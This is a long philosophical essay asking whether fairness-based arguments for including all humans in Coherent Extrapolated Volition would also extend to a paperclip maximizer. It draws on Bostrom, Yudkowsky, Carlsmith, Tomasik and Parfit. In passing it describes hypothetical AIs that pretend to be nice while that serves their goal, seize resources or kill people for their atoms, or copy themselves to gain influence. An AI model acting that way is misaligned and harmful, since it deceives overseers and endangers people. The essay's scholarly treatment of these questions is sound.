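# Whether fairness-based inclusion would extend to AI systems with alien goals

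## What is a paperclip maximizer, and what would it mean to give it a share of the future?

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final goal is to make the number of paperclips as large as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment, mostly to show how a powerful machine could be dangerous without malice. It is also a hard case for theories of fairness. Many people hold that someone who could shape the whole future would have to give a say to divergent humans, meaning humans whose values would still differ from that person's after full information and reflection. The argument for this view, called the inclusion argument, usually rests on preference utilitarianism, contractualism or cosmopolitanism. If these moral theories require a say for people with very different goals, they may also require one for a machine whose only goal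 is paperclips.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early published version of the example. His machine is a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, and it turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits the example to him, while GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a community wiki page, traces it to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. According to the wiki page, paperclips suited the example because they carry little emotional charge and nobody is likely to build such a machine. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal that its makers never gave it, though many readers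 took the story to be about a careless instruction. On either reading, the goal is already the machine's own by the time anyone asks what we owe it in fairness. The example does not describe present AI systems, whose language models show a consistently good grasp of morality, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out.

### Why thinking harder would not change its goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, a very intelligent machine need not ever come to see making paperclips as pointless. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends,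 and the thesis depends heavily on this narrow definition. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which rich aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a given plan would yield, or which plan would yield the most. They would also remember to eat, and would do scientific research where it helped. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without payment, and the reasoning would be no harder.

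Reflecting on its goal would not lead a maximizer to abandon it either. In Arbital's illustration, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he judges the offer by his current values, which condemn murder. A maximizer would likewise decline to rewrite itself to care about human welfare, because the rewritten machine would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists some circumstances in which an agent would change its final goals, for instance to make its promises credible to partners who can inspect those goals. But a maximizer that did this would be doing it to get more paperclips from the resulting deals, without having realized that paperclips are worthless.

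A paperclip maximizer chooses between outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, while a human who deliberates tries, well or badly, to choose by how good they are. The maximizer isn't making a mistake about value. Its beliefs about paperclips may be entirely true, and it may even predict without error everything humans will ever say about what is good. In Arbital's account, it therefore doesn't disagree with anyone about what is good, because it never tries to answer that question. One reason to listen to people with strange values is that they may have seen something about what is good that others missed. That reason doesn't extend to the maximizer, because its conduct is no evidence about what is good.

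*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that an absolute separation of intelligence and values is highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair point about organisms, but it counts less against Bostrom, who expects evolved aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, and who makes his claim about artificial minds with no such history. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects instead that writers on AI risk slide from claiming that an agent like the paperclip maximizer is possible to claiming that one is likely. The difference matters a great deal for predicting the future, but a possible agent is enough to test a moral principle. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends roughly this weaker claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary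 goals can exist.

The most important objection here would come from metaethics, where some might hold that anyone who truly knows what is right must be moved by it. Arbital calls this view universalist moral internalism and concedes that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Its adherents should expect a fully informed maximizer to stop wanting paperclips, so for them the hard case disappears. Bostrom grants that a perfectly *rational* agent might have to respond to moral facts, but denies that a perfectly *intelligent* one must. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

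### Who gets a say

Suppose someone could decide how the resources of the future will be used, including the matter and energy of distant galaxies. Whose wishes should guide the decision? In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered a literal version of this situation, in which the programmers of the first superintelligence could give it any goal. He proposed that it should do what idealized humans would agree in wanting, rather than what the programmers themselves want. Idealized humans are people as they would be if they knew more and had reflected fully. The proposal is known as CEV.

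The programmers first choose the extrapolation base, the set of agents whose idealized values go into the process. Yudkowsky's base is humanity as it now exists. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which gives a fuller account, weights everyone in the base equally and includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI.

The AI then works out what each of these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words without helping him. Idealizing can also remove a wish altogether. In another case, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives public-spirited reasons, but he actually hates Steve and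 believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants in the relevant sense.

With the idealized wishes in hand, the AI looks for those that cohere. This is not a head count: a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one in 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about. Where the wishes scatter, the AI should leave people to their own devices. Arbital's contrast is that nearly all humans, once idealized, might want not to be turned into paperclips, and yet might never agree on pizza toppings. (The maximizer thus already has a part in the exposition of CEV, as the thing humanity wants protection from.)

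Yudkowsky thought of CEV as a first step whose output could rewrite the process itself, and he regarded even the rules for weighing agreement as provisional. For example, he left it to the idealized majority of humans to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens. A non-human therefore has no say of its own at the start, and it can gain a great deal from CEV only if idealized humans want it to.

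In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against this boundary using Yudkowsky's own reasons for including every human, such as fairness and not being a jerk. He finds it plausible that the reasons for including all of humanity also support including certain AIs with different values, at least if humans already share the world with them when the choice is made. The paperclip maximizer is the hardest test of this idea because idealization would not soften its goal. Better information would lead Fred to choose box B instead of box A, but it would only lead the maximizer to build a better paperclip factory.

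### Standing, weight, share and the goodness of goals

"Giving the machine a share" is imprecise because it can refer to at least four different things. An agent has standing if others must take its interests or claims into account for its own sake. Its weight is how much it counts relative to other agents with standing. Its share is the portion of resources or influence over the future that it ends up with. Whether its goals are good is a separate question about what those goals would bring into the world.

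Carlsmith mentions a neighbour called Maria who collects stamps. Suppose her town has one spare room, which Maria wants for her albums and a choir of forty wants for rehearsals. Maria has standing, and the council would wrong her if it threw her application away unread. If the council counts each resident equally, she has the weight of one person against the choir's forty, and her share may be a single cupboard or nothing. The council can decide this without anyone believing that stamps matter much. Even if nearly everyone thinks music is the better use of the room, nobody is entitled to burn her albums. The town may also spend more each year on the statue in its square than it ever will on Maria, although the statue has no standing.

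Standing, weight and a share of the future are also separate for the machine. If the programmers included one maximizer in CEV's extrapolation base, it would have standing and the weight of one member among some eight billion. It would very likely receive no share, because hardly anyone else's idealized wishes would cohere with its own. A rule that divided the galaxies into private plots, one for each agent with standing, would give it a vast share even if everyone else considered the result a waste. So a person can accept the machine's standing without expecting a future full of paperclips, and rejecting such a future doesn't show that the machine lacks standing.

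Disputes over weight arise just as much among humans. A reader's comment on Arbital's CEV entry lists rival schemes: equal weight for each living person, equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, weight by present influence in the world, and equal weight for all humans who have ever lived. Some of these schemes differ in whom they include, but weighting by influence can include everyone and still leave the poor with almost nothing.

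In his 2003 paper, Bostrom says that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He adds that if the total is enormous, the exact division matters less, because even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life. This is reassuring to anyone who mainly wants a good life, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer. No number of paperclips is enough for the maximizer, so it would still have a use for everyone else's share however large its own was.

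Carlsmith separates how good a goal is from how we should treat the agent that has it. He thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but also that a liberal society should leave in peace a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips. These two judgments are compatible, though they will be in tension once the group becomes rich enough to own most of the future.

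### Three versions of the machine, three grounds for including it

People usually picture a paperclip maximizer as a machine that kills everyone, which can lead them to rule out giving it a share of the future too early. Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs with different values will kill people and take what is theirs from the fear that such AIs will steer the future towards worthless things. Existing moral norms give a lot of guidance on the first, including that people may defend themselves with force, but much less on the second taken alone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat the moral status of machines and the harm they may do as separate questions. It helps to consider three machines with the same goal.

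The conscious law-abiding maximizer has experiences of some kind and follows the laws and agreements that bind everyone else. The unconscious law-abiding maximizer behaves the same way but has no experiences, and whether it therefore lacks standing is disputed. The killing maximizer, conscious or not, takes what it needs by force, including human bodies.

An agent that wants only paperclips cannot respect the law for its own sake. A law-abiding maximizer obeys because punishment or lost trade would leave it with fewer paperclips. Arbital observes that a capable maximizer could pretend to be nice for as long as that served its goal. The two law-abiding versions therefore include a stipulation that obeying the law will continue to yield more paperclips than breaking it. Carlsmith's paperclip-loving humans are easier to trust because they are also kind and cooperative, so sympathy for them does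 not automatically extend to a machine that lacks those traits.

Preference utilitarianism, one of the theories that might include these machines, holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added up impartially. Carlsmith describes it as the extreme form of a more ordinary decency, which gives some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it.

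Contractualism is a family of views according to which fair principles are the ones suitably placed parties would agree to, or could not reasonably reject. In some versions the parties bargain for their own advantage, and in others they look for terms that each can justify to the rest.

Cosmopolitanism is the view that moral concern extends beyond one's own group, culture or kind. It opposes favouritism towards one's own side, but does not by itself settle what makes an outsider deserve concern, or how much.

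## Do the reasons for including every human apply only to humans?

The programmers in Yudkowsky's scenario could choose to extrapolate only themselves, but Yudkowsky gave several reasons for extrapolating every human instead. Some of these reasons appear under headings that mention "humankind" or "modern-day humans", but that wording may not show that they apply only to humans, since there was nobody else to object in 2004. A better test is to suppose that a paperclip maximizer already exists alongside the programmers when they choose, and work out what each reason would then imply.

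### Applying Yudkowsky's reasons to the machine

One reason for including every human is that the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else, and building a superintelligence gives them no right to appoint themselves to decide humanity's destiny. Read literally, this reason covers only humans, because humanity's destiny belongs to them. But a superintelligence would settle much more than human affairs. Carlsmith points out that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, and the maximizer's future would be at stake as well. If the reason is that people should govern their own affairs, it gives humans no authority over the galaxies. If it is that nobody should appoint themselves to decide for everyone, then humans who settle the whole future without the maximizer are doing what Yudkowsky warned the programmers against. Neither reading shows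 that the maximizer should get a vote, though, because a rule that all votes are equal doesn't specify who gets one.

Yudkowsky's account of fairness filters advice. He imagines a man called Dennis who says it would be fair for him to own the world. Before considering anyone's advice, Yudkowsky deletes the adviser's own name and looks at the general policy that remains. Deleting Dennis's name from "give the world to Dennis" leaves no policy to consider. The filter doesn't depend on species, and the paperclip maximizer passes it because "make as many paperclips as possible" contains no name to delete. The maximizer's preference is impersonal, meaning it is about how the world is and not about how the maximizer's own life goes. Many humans have impersonal preferences too, and a programmer who wants everyone to live by his scripture would also pass.

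For cases like that, Yudkowsky relies on a further rule, that the programmers should act as they would want someone else to act in their place. He tests it by imagining that al-Qaeda programmers are about to build the first superintelligence, and are competent and cautious enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in the same position. He would never follow the Qur'an, so they need advice he could accept, and their best argument for it is that he would want them to follow the same advice. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, since they could hardly ask him to include only Muslims.

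If a maximizer takes the terrorists' place, only part of this reasoning still works. The terrorists want a wide base partly because they might be mistaken and other people's judgement might correct them. A maximizer doesn't have this worry, because its goal isn't a judgement that could be mistaken. Judged by that goal, "include everyone" would be terrible advice. But reciprocity still applies. Humans would certainly want a say if a maximizer were about to build a superintelligence. If the programmers should act as they would want others to act in their place, they have a reason to give the maximizer a say. Carlsmith similarly says we should try to be agents that aliens, if they were about to create us, would not fear the way Yudkowsky fears paperclip maximizers.

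Yudkowsky keeps Dennis in the extrapolation base with everyone else, even though Dennis would take the whole world if he could and Yudkowsky would not want him running the project. So someone who argues that reciprocity is owed only to those who would return it is proposing a restriction that Yudkowsky doesn't apply to humans.

Yudkowsky also describes CEV as his attempt not to be a jerk. Arbital asks what the least jerky thing a person with such power could do would be. Someone who gives everybody a volcano lair because he thinks they're neat is being a jerk to everyone who doesn't want one, even though he isn't being selfish. Someone who extrapolates only his friends' volitions is being a jerk to everyone else. Arbital includes small children and uncontacted tribes partly for this reason, and partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. The maximizer will be present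 too. But a person can't be a jerk to a thermostat, and the aim of not being a jerk cannot settle whether an unconscious maximizer is more like a thermostat or a member of an uncontacted tribe.

The wish to avoid a fight is a different kind of reason because its strength depends on how much power the excluded party has. If people expect the programmers' values to rule forever, they have a motive to fight over who the programmers are. In Arbital's version, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow her idealized values and not Bob's. Extrapolating everyone's values is then the Schelling point, the option people can settle on because it stands out. The programmers would have the same reason to include a maximizer that could sabotage the project as they would to include a hostile government. This reason would barely apply to a feeble maximizer and may be strongest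 for the killing maximizer.

That last result suggests that peacekeeping and fairness are different aims. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry makes the same point about humans. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter says, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Equal weight wouldn't achieve this, because it would take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators now have. By this logic, a powerful machine could claim far more than one vote among eight billion, while a poor farmer could claim very little.

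### Why the base stops at living humans

In *CEV*, a critique that was online by January 2013, Brian Tomasik asked why the base should contain only humans, and not also animals, dead humans, or humans who might have been born but weren't. He also asked, "Why not paperclip maximizers?" He objected that wherever the programmers draw the line, they have already put their own values into the process. Tomasik, a utilitarian who cares mainly about reducing suffering, wasn't advocating for paperclip maximizers.

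He concluded that he would rather have his own values extrapolated. Humanity's include some that he finds abhorrent, such as the wish to send members of other religions to eternal torture, and he doubted that reflection would remove them all. He even suggested that a future of paperclips might contain far less suffering than one directed by humanity's idealized values. (In a later note he said that by 2013–2014 he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems.)

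Yudkowsky had already admitted that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". This admission is less damaging than Tomasik supposes, since some choices about whom to include can be better than others even if every choice expresses a value. One commenter on Tomasik's post defended drawing the line at humans, saying that excluding some people's values would break the symmetry between humans and encourage a race to launch the first AI. Another replied that the only group that isn't arbitrary is the community of all conscious minds. That group would include a conscious maximizer but not an unconscious one.

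Arbital's entry gives three arguments for leaving out other mammals:

- If humans ought to give mammals a say, idealized humans will see this and do it. Including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent.
- Mammals might turn out to have very strange idealized wishes. In Arbital's example, the animals outvote the humans and choose to become God-Emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
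- Mammals aren't sponsoring the project, and they won't get angry if it ignores them. People who care about them can use their own share of influence to protect them.

Arbital then concedes that the first two arguments apply equally to a base of only the project's contributors. The contributors' idealized selves could let everyone else in later, and the rest of humanity might also want something horrible. So the case for including all humans but no cows rests on the third argument, which is about who is in a position to object.

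One argument for leaving cows out of CEV is that they cannot object to it. Arbital leaves out the dead for the same reason, remarking that the physicist Leo Szilard won't rise from the grave to rebuke anyone. A capable paperclip maximizer that shares the world with the programmers could object and could also withdraw its cooperation, so this argument favours including it.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret rejects the argument that idealized humans can be trusted to decide later. He proposes Sentientist CEV, which would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and possible digital minds. His case rests on two imaginary alternatives to CEV, one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the AI lab and another that extrapolates only men. After enough reflection, men might care about women's interests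 as much as their own. But they might not, and women would then count only as far as men happened to care about them. Few people would accept this if they could extrapolate everybody, and Moret argues that CEV puts sentient non-humans in the same position as the women.

Moret thinks nonhumans are in a worse position than humans. Humans tend to care less about beings who are unlike them, and factory farming gives some idea of how much less. The possible harm is also greater, because a civilization with a superintelligence might spread wild animals to other planets or run vast simulations full of suffering minds. He calls his reasons pro tanto, which means other considerations could outweigh them.

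Moret's proposal would include the conscious maximizer, however it behaves, and exclude the unconscious one. But the harms he describes are mostly suffering and neglect, and the programmers could protect a conscious maximizer from both by looking after its welfare, without making any paperclips. Moret therefore gives a good reason to grant the machine standing if it is conscious, but a weaker reason to let its goal influence what happens to the galaxies.

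Arbital does contain one way of excluding dangerous agents that doesn't depend on species. It comes in response to the fear that 90% of humanity, even after idealization, would be happy to keep artificial people as slaves. In that case the project would go through three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone, and the contributors' idealized selves vote only on whether to accept the result.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's idealized decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote once more.
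3. If they reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

Arbital defends the second stage as poetic justice, arguing that people who think it's fine to act unilaterally can't complain when others exclude them unilaterally. A paperclip maximizer would clearly fail this test. Even a law-abiding one respects others only because doing so helps it reach its goals, and with unchecked power it would no longer have that reason. But a human with the same attitude to power would fail too, and the test applies only after a first attempt that counts everyone. If the programmers treated the maximizer as they treat Dennis, it would be in the base for the first attempt and might lose its place in the second.

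### Carlsmith's symmetry argument

Carlsmith argues for a wider base in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). "Clippy" is a nickname for the maximizer.

1. The programmers should give all of humanity a say, for reasons such as fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as they would want others to act in their place.
2. When they choose, they already share the world with many AIs that are at least as intelligent as humans, have moral standing, and have very different values.
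3. The reasons in (1) apply to these AIs too, unless some relevant difference separates them from humans.
4. "They are not human" is not a relevant difference. To exclude them for that is speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species.
5. "Their values would make the future worse by our lights" is not a relevant difference either. It would also exclude many humans and, in the limit, everyone but the programmers.
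6. Nobody has supplied a better reason to exclude them.
7. So the programmers should plausibly include these AIs in the extrapolation base.

Carlsmith is tentative about the conclusion and leaves room for a clear reason that isn't speciesist. He calls the paperclip maximizer "an unfortunate cartoon" of an AI with different values, so it isn't mainly what he has in mind. Of the three machines described earlier, the conscious law-abiding maximizer fits his conditions best. He is unusually open to respecting AIs that aren't conscious, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

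Without the condition in (2) that the AIs already share the world, the argument might seem to require building maximizers in order to be fair to them. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky's main advice, at least as of 2008, was not to create AIs that have moral standing and different values until we are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but fears that we will need a better plan, because somebody may create them anyway.

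The condition is open to abuse. A commenter on Tomasik's post imagined someone who clones himself faster than average until his values dominate the population, and a machine might be able to copy itself much more easily. Another commenter answered that if the AI extrapolated people before the cloning race began, they could forbid cloning for influence or give clones less weight. That would address a flood of new maximizers, but not a machine that already existed.

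The word "speciesism" is not enough to defend premise (4). Most people think that parents may favour their own children, and someone might argue that humans may favour humans in a similar way. But Yudkowsky's reasons are meant to stop the programmers from favouring those close to them. A programmer isn't allowed to act on his ties to his family and country, which are usually stronger than his ties to the species as a whole. If kinship could justify excluding the machine, it's hard to see why it couldn't also justify excluding human strangers.

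### Would the same reason exclude most humans?

Premise (5) looks doubtful for a paperclip maximizer. If most people controlled the galaxies, they would presumably do something better with them than make paperclips. So why shouldn't the programmers include everyone whose idealized values would lead to a decent future, and exclude everyone else?

In *An even deeper atheism*, another essay from his series, Carlsmith explains why this rule might exclude most humans. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful agent whose values differed slightly from human values could ruin the future. An agent with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. An agent that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that produce pleasant illusions.

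The nearest thing to a formal argument for fragility is known as extremal Goodhart. Let U be the true value of an outcome, and let V be its value according to a slightly mistaken standard. Among familiar outcomes U and V go up and down together, so an agent that pursues V does fairly well by U. A very powerful agent searches through a much larger set of outcomes, and there the correlation between U and V is supposed to break down. To learn that an outcome has the highest possible V then tells us almost nothing about U:

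E[U | V is at its maximum] ≈ E[U]

The right-hand side is the average true value of an outcome picked at random from the larger set. Nearly all arrangements of matter and energy are worthless by most people's standards, so the average is close to zero, and so is the expected value of the future the agent creates. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

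In this argument, V could be another person's idealized values instead of a machine's. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with illusions. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, agree about much in ordinary life. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith compares this to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then run to opposite ends of the Bay Area, a comparison borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander.

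Selfish people raise a more ordinary version of the problem, since Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves. At the extreme, a person who believed in fragility could trust nobody else with the future, or even himself next year, because reading a book or falling in love might change his values before then.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this extreme view. He expects a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he attributes much of the problem to the assumption that some agent will rule the universe unchecked. People have never needed identical values to live together, partly because no one could simply impose their own.

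This makes premise (5) weaker than it first appears. If value is extremely fragile, a rule against agents whose values would ruin the future excludes nearly every human, as Carlsmith says. But if value is less fragile, as he seems to think, the programmers could set a threshold that excludes the paperclip maximizer but not most humans. His argument is therefore more persuasive for AIs whose values differ moderately from ours than for the paperclip maximizer.

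Even so, a threshold would not separate humans from machines. Some of the people on Tomasik's list want unbelievers tortured forever, and a universe that suited them would be much worse than one full of paperclips. Programmers who excluded the maximizer because of its effect on the future would have to exclude these people first, and would then no longer be including every human. They could include both and rely on everyone else to outweigh them. But they cannot include these people on grounds of fairness and exclude the maximizer on grounds of results unless they can explain why fairness does not apply to the maximizer.

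Any threshold of this kind also faces the objection that the programmers would be judging other people's values by their own. Yudkowsky argued for a wide base in order to restrain that.

### If human values converge

A common reply is that humans would agree if they knew more and reflected long enough, so their goals are not alien to one another in the way a paperclip maximizer's would be. One commenter on Tomasik's post argued that a fundamental disagreement between humans would require massively complex mutations, which are vastly improbable. The commenter didn't know what CEV would do with a human and a paperclip maximizer, but thought that humans by themselves were "pretty similar".

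Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". It assumes that there is a suitable way to idealize people, that they would be disposed to reflect in that way, and that their shared biology and upbringing would bring their values close enough together to escape the fragility argument. Yudkowsky has argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals, so he expects its reflection to lead almost anywhere. Carlsmith asks what would prevent human reflection from doing the same. Humans start closer to one another than to an AI, but nobody has shown how close they must start for their values to converge.

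Similar minds can also want incompatible things. Another commenter on Tomasik's post observed that many people want to be more prosperous than their peers. Two neighbours who share this desire can't both satisfy it. Convergence would require such desires to fade with reflection, or at least to matter less once people had plenty. Carlsmith adds that if human desires can level off like this, it may be possible to build AIs whose desires do too.

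CEV doesn't assume full convergence. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether morally cautious AI projects would have anything to fight over. He also said that an idealized 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Arbital likewise describes it as unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions.

Suppose that human values do fully converge. The programmers could then extrapolate only their own values and, barring errors in the process, get the same future as if they had extrapolated everyone's. Convergence would thus let them include the rest of humanity without giving anything up, but it gives no reason to think that fairness requires them to. The inclusion argument was meant to show that people should share the future even with those who want something else, and give up some of their own plans to do so.

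If convergence is only partial, some humans will still diverge from the rest, and including them will require some sacrifice, though probably much less than including a paperclip maximizer would. If fairness requires the programmers to make the smaller sacrifice, they can't justify refusing the maximizer without explaining how large a sacrifice fairness can require.

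## Does a paperclip maximizer have preferences of the kind that count?

Unrestricted preference utilitarianism counts every preference, whatever it is about and whoever has it. The paperclip maximizer plainly prefers more paperclips, so the theory includes it.

Most philosophers would discount some preferences, and one of their restrictions might exclude the paperclip maximizer's. But the inclusion argument was meant to protect humans with divergent values, so a restriction that also excluded their preferences would defeat the argument's purpose.

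### Preferences about one's own life

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never learns of it. If every fulfilled desire makes a person's life go better, the recovery improved Parfit's life too. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the unrestricted view. He then considers a narrower one, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life.

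In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) credits the philosopher Mark Overvold with a similar rule, under which a desire counts only if the desirer is an essential part of what is desired. A rough test is whether the desired outcome could come about if the desirer had never existed. The wish for the stranger's recovery fails this test because the stranger could recover even if the well-wisher had never existed, while the desire to be a good parent passes because nobody can be a good parent without existing.

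The maximizer fails this test. A trillion paperclips could exist in a universe that never contained it, and by its own standard that universe would be just as good. It would let someone melt it down for wire if that led to more paperclips overall. Desire theorists usually count only what an agent wants for its own sake, and paperclips are all the maximizer wants in that way. It wants to survive and keep its factories only as a means to making more of them.

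A paperclip maximizer could not make its goal about itself by rephrasing it as a desire to be an agent who lives in a universe full of paperclips. A desire to live in a universe with certain contents is really a desire about the contents. Parfit's example is that when he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to Confucius.

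The Success Theory counts some desires about things a person never experiences. Parfit imagines an exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. If he simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, his own life is no worse on this theory. But suppose he worked hard to give them a good start, and their lives fail because of mistakes he made in raising them. Then he has failed at something he was trying to do with his life, and his life is worse even though he never finds out.

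By the same reasoning, the restriction would admit a machine that wanted to be a successful *maker* of paperclips but exclude the paperclip maximizer, which doesn't care who makes them. That is an odd distinction to base fairness on, since the two machines might run exactly the same factories.

It also divides a single human's wishes. A mason might work on a cathedral that his successors will finish two hundred years after his death. His wish to do his part well counts, but his wish that the cathedral stand, whoever builds it, does not. Someone who wants humanity to reach a utopia she will never see is in the same position.

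The mason also wants food, warmth and company, so he keeps his standing when we discount his hopes for the cathedral. The maximizer wants only paperclips, so it has no standing left once we discount that goal. This might look like the fair distinction that a defender of human privilege needs, since every human being seems to have a life of their own to care about.

But while the distinction would protect humans, it would also undermine the argument for inclusion. As Bostrom noted, even a tiny share of an enormous total would secure a good life. The remaining question is how to use the rest, and most people's preferences about distant galaxies are impersonal. A rule that counted only self-regarding preferences would give humans with divergent values a comfortable life but no say over anything else.

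A preference utilitarian may not need the restriction anyway. Parfit was asking what is good *for* someone. He could hold that the stranger's recovery did him no good and still think his wish gave other people some reason to help the stranger. The restriction has force against utilitarians who count preferences because satisfying them benefits the people who have them, but much less against those who think what others want matters in itself.

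### Preferences about other people

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, objected to counting what he called external preferences. A personal preference is about what one will have or do oneself, and an external preference is about what other people will have or do. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If their preference counts, each swimmer gets extra weight because somebody else approves of swimming. A person whom many neighbours despise would lose weight in the same way. Dworkin wanted utilitarians to ignore external preferences so that each person really would count equally. (T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism contains a related filter, for impersonal reasons.)

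It's unclear whether Dworkin's ban on counting external preferences covers the maximizer. The machine neither admires nor despises anyone and has no view about which people deserve more, so counting its preference wouldn't double anyone's vote. However, it has a preference about what everybody does with their steel. If "external" covers everything outside one's own share, its preference is entirely external and the ban excludes it.

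On that reading, the ban also excludes a wish that strangers should worship in a cathedral after one's death, or that people should flourish in a distant utopia. It excludes the wish for a utopia more clearly than the wish for paperclips, because a utopia consists of other people's lives. The economist Ng reaches a similar result by arguing that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others where that concern makes their preferences depart from their own welfare. If someone would gladly give up a holiday to help a stranger, the evaluation would then count only their enjoyment of the holiday.

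The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower ban in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He would ignore antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards a person can't oblige anyone to help with that person's hatreds.

Harsanyi's ban on antisocial preferences does not apply to a law-abiding maximizer that buys scrap metal and fills its own warehouse. More surprisingly, it does not apply to a maximizer that kills people for their atoms either, at least if the ban is about motives. That maximizer bears its victims no ill will and would spare them if their atoms were useless. Its preference would therefore be counted, though the victims' preference for staying alive would normally outweigh it. Yet the ban does exclude some ordinary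 human preferences, such as an envious person's wish to be richer than the neighbours. Harsanyi could widen it to cover any preference that would harm others if someone pursued it without limit, but it would then also exclude most ambitions.

Perhaps a paperclip maximizer's preferences don't count because paperclips are worthless. Parfit borrows from John Rawls the example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he could do important work in applied mathematics. On the Success Theory, counting grass could be what is best for him. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, wanted to avoid results like this, so he held that a person's good is what that person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. If nobody has a reason to want vast numbers of useless paperclips, Sidgwick's condition excludes the maximizer's preferences. But it also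 excludes the man's wish to count grass, and somebody has to decide which desires are in harmony with reason.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Carlsmith understands why preference utilitarianism appeals to people who dislike imposing their own will on the world, since it promises a compromise among everyone's wills. But he thinks the pure version fails in the cases of merely possible people, paperclip maximizers and, above all, sadists. He described the problem as a dilemma in an earlier essay on altruism. Anyone who wants to help others impartially must either restrict which of their preferences count or count them all, and both options have drawbacks.

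If you count only people's preferences about their own lives, you impose your will on them. Suppose you could either buy Carlsmith a luxury cruise or raise the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia by 5%. He asks you to choose the utopia, even if he will never see it. If you send him on the cruise because only his own life counts, he will be angry, and it is strange for a purely altruistic act to leave him wishing you had done something else.

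In another of his examples, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally. You can give them five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. Both want Sally to have the nine, and reflection wouldn't change their minds. A hedonist would still give them five each, because that produces more pleasure in total. Dworkin's ban would also disregard the part of Bob's preference about Sally.

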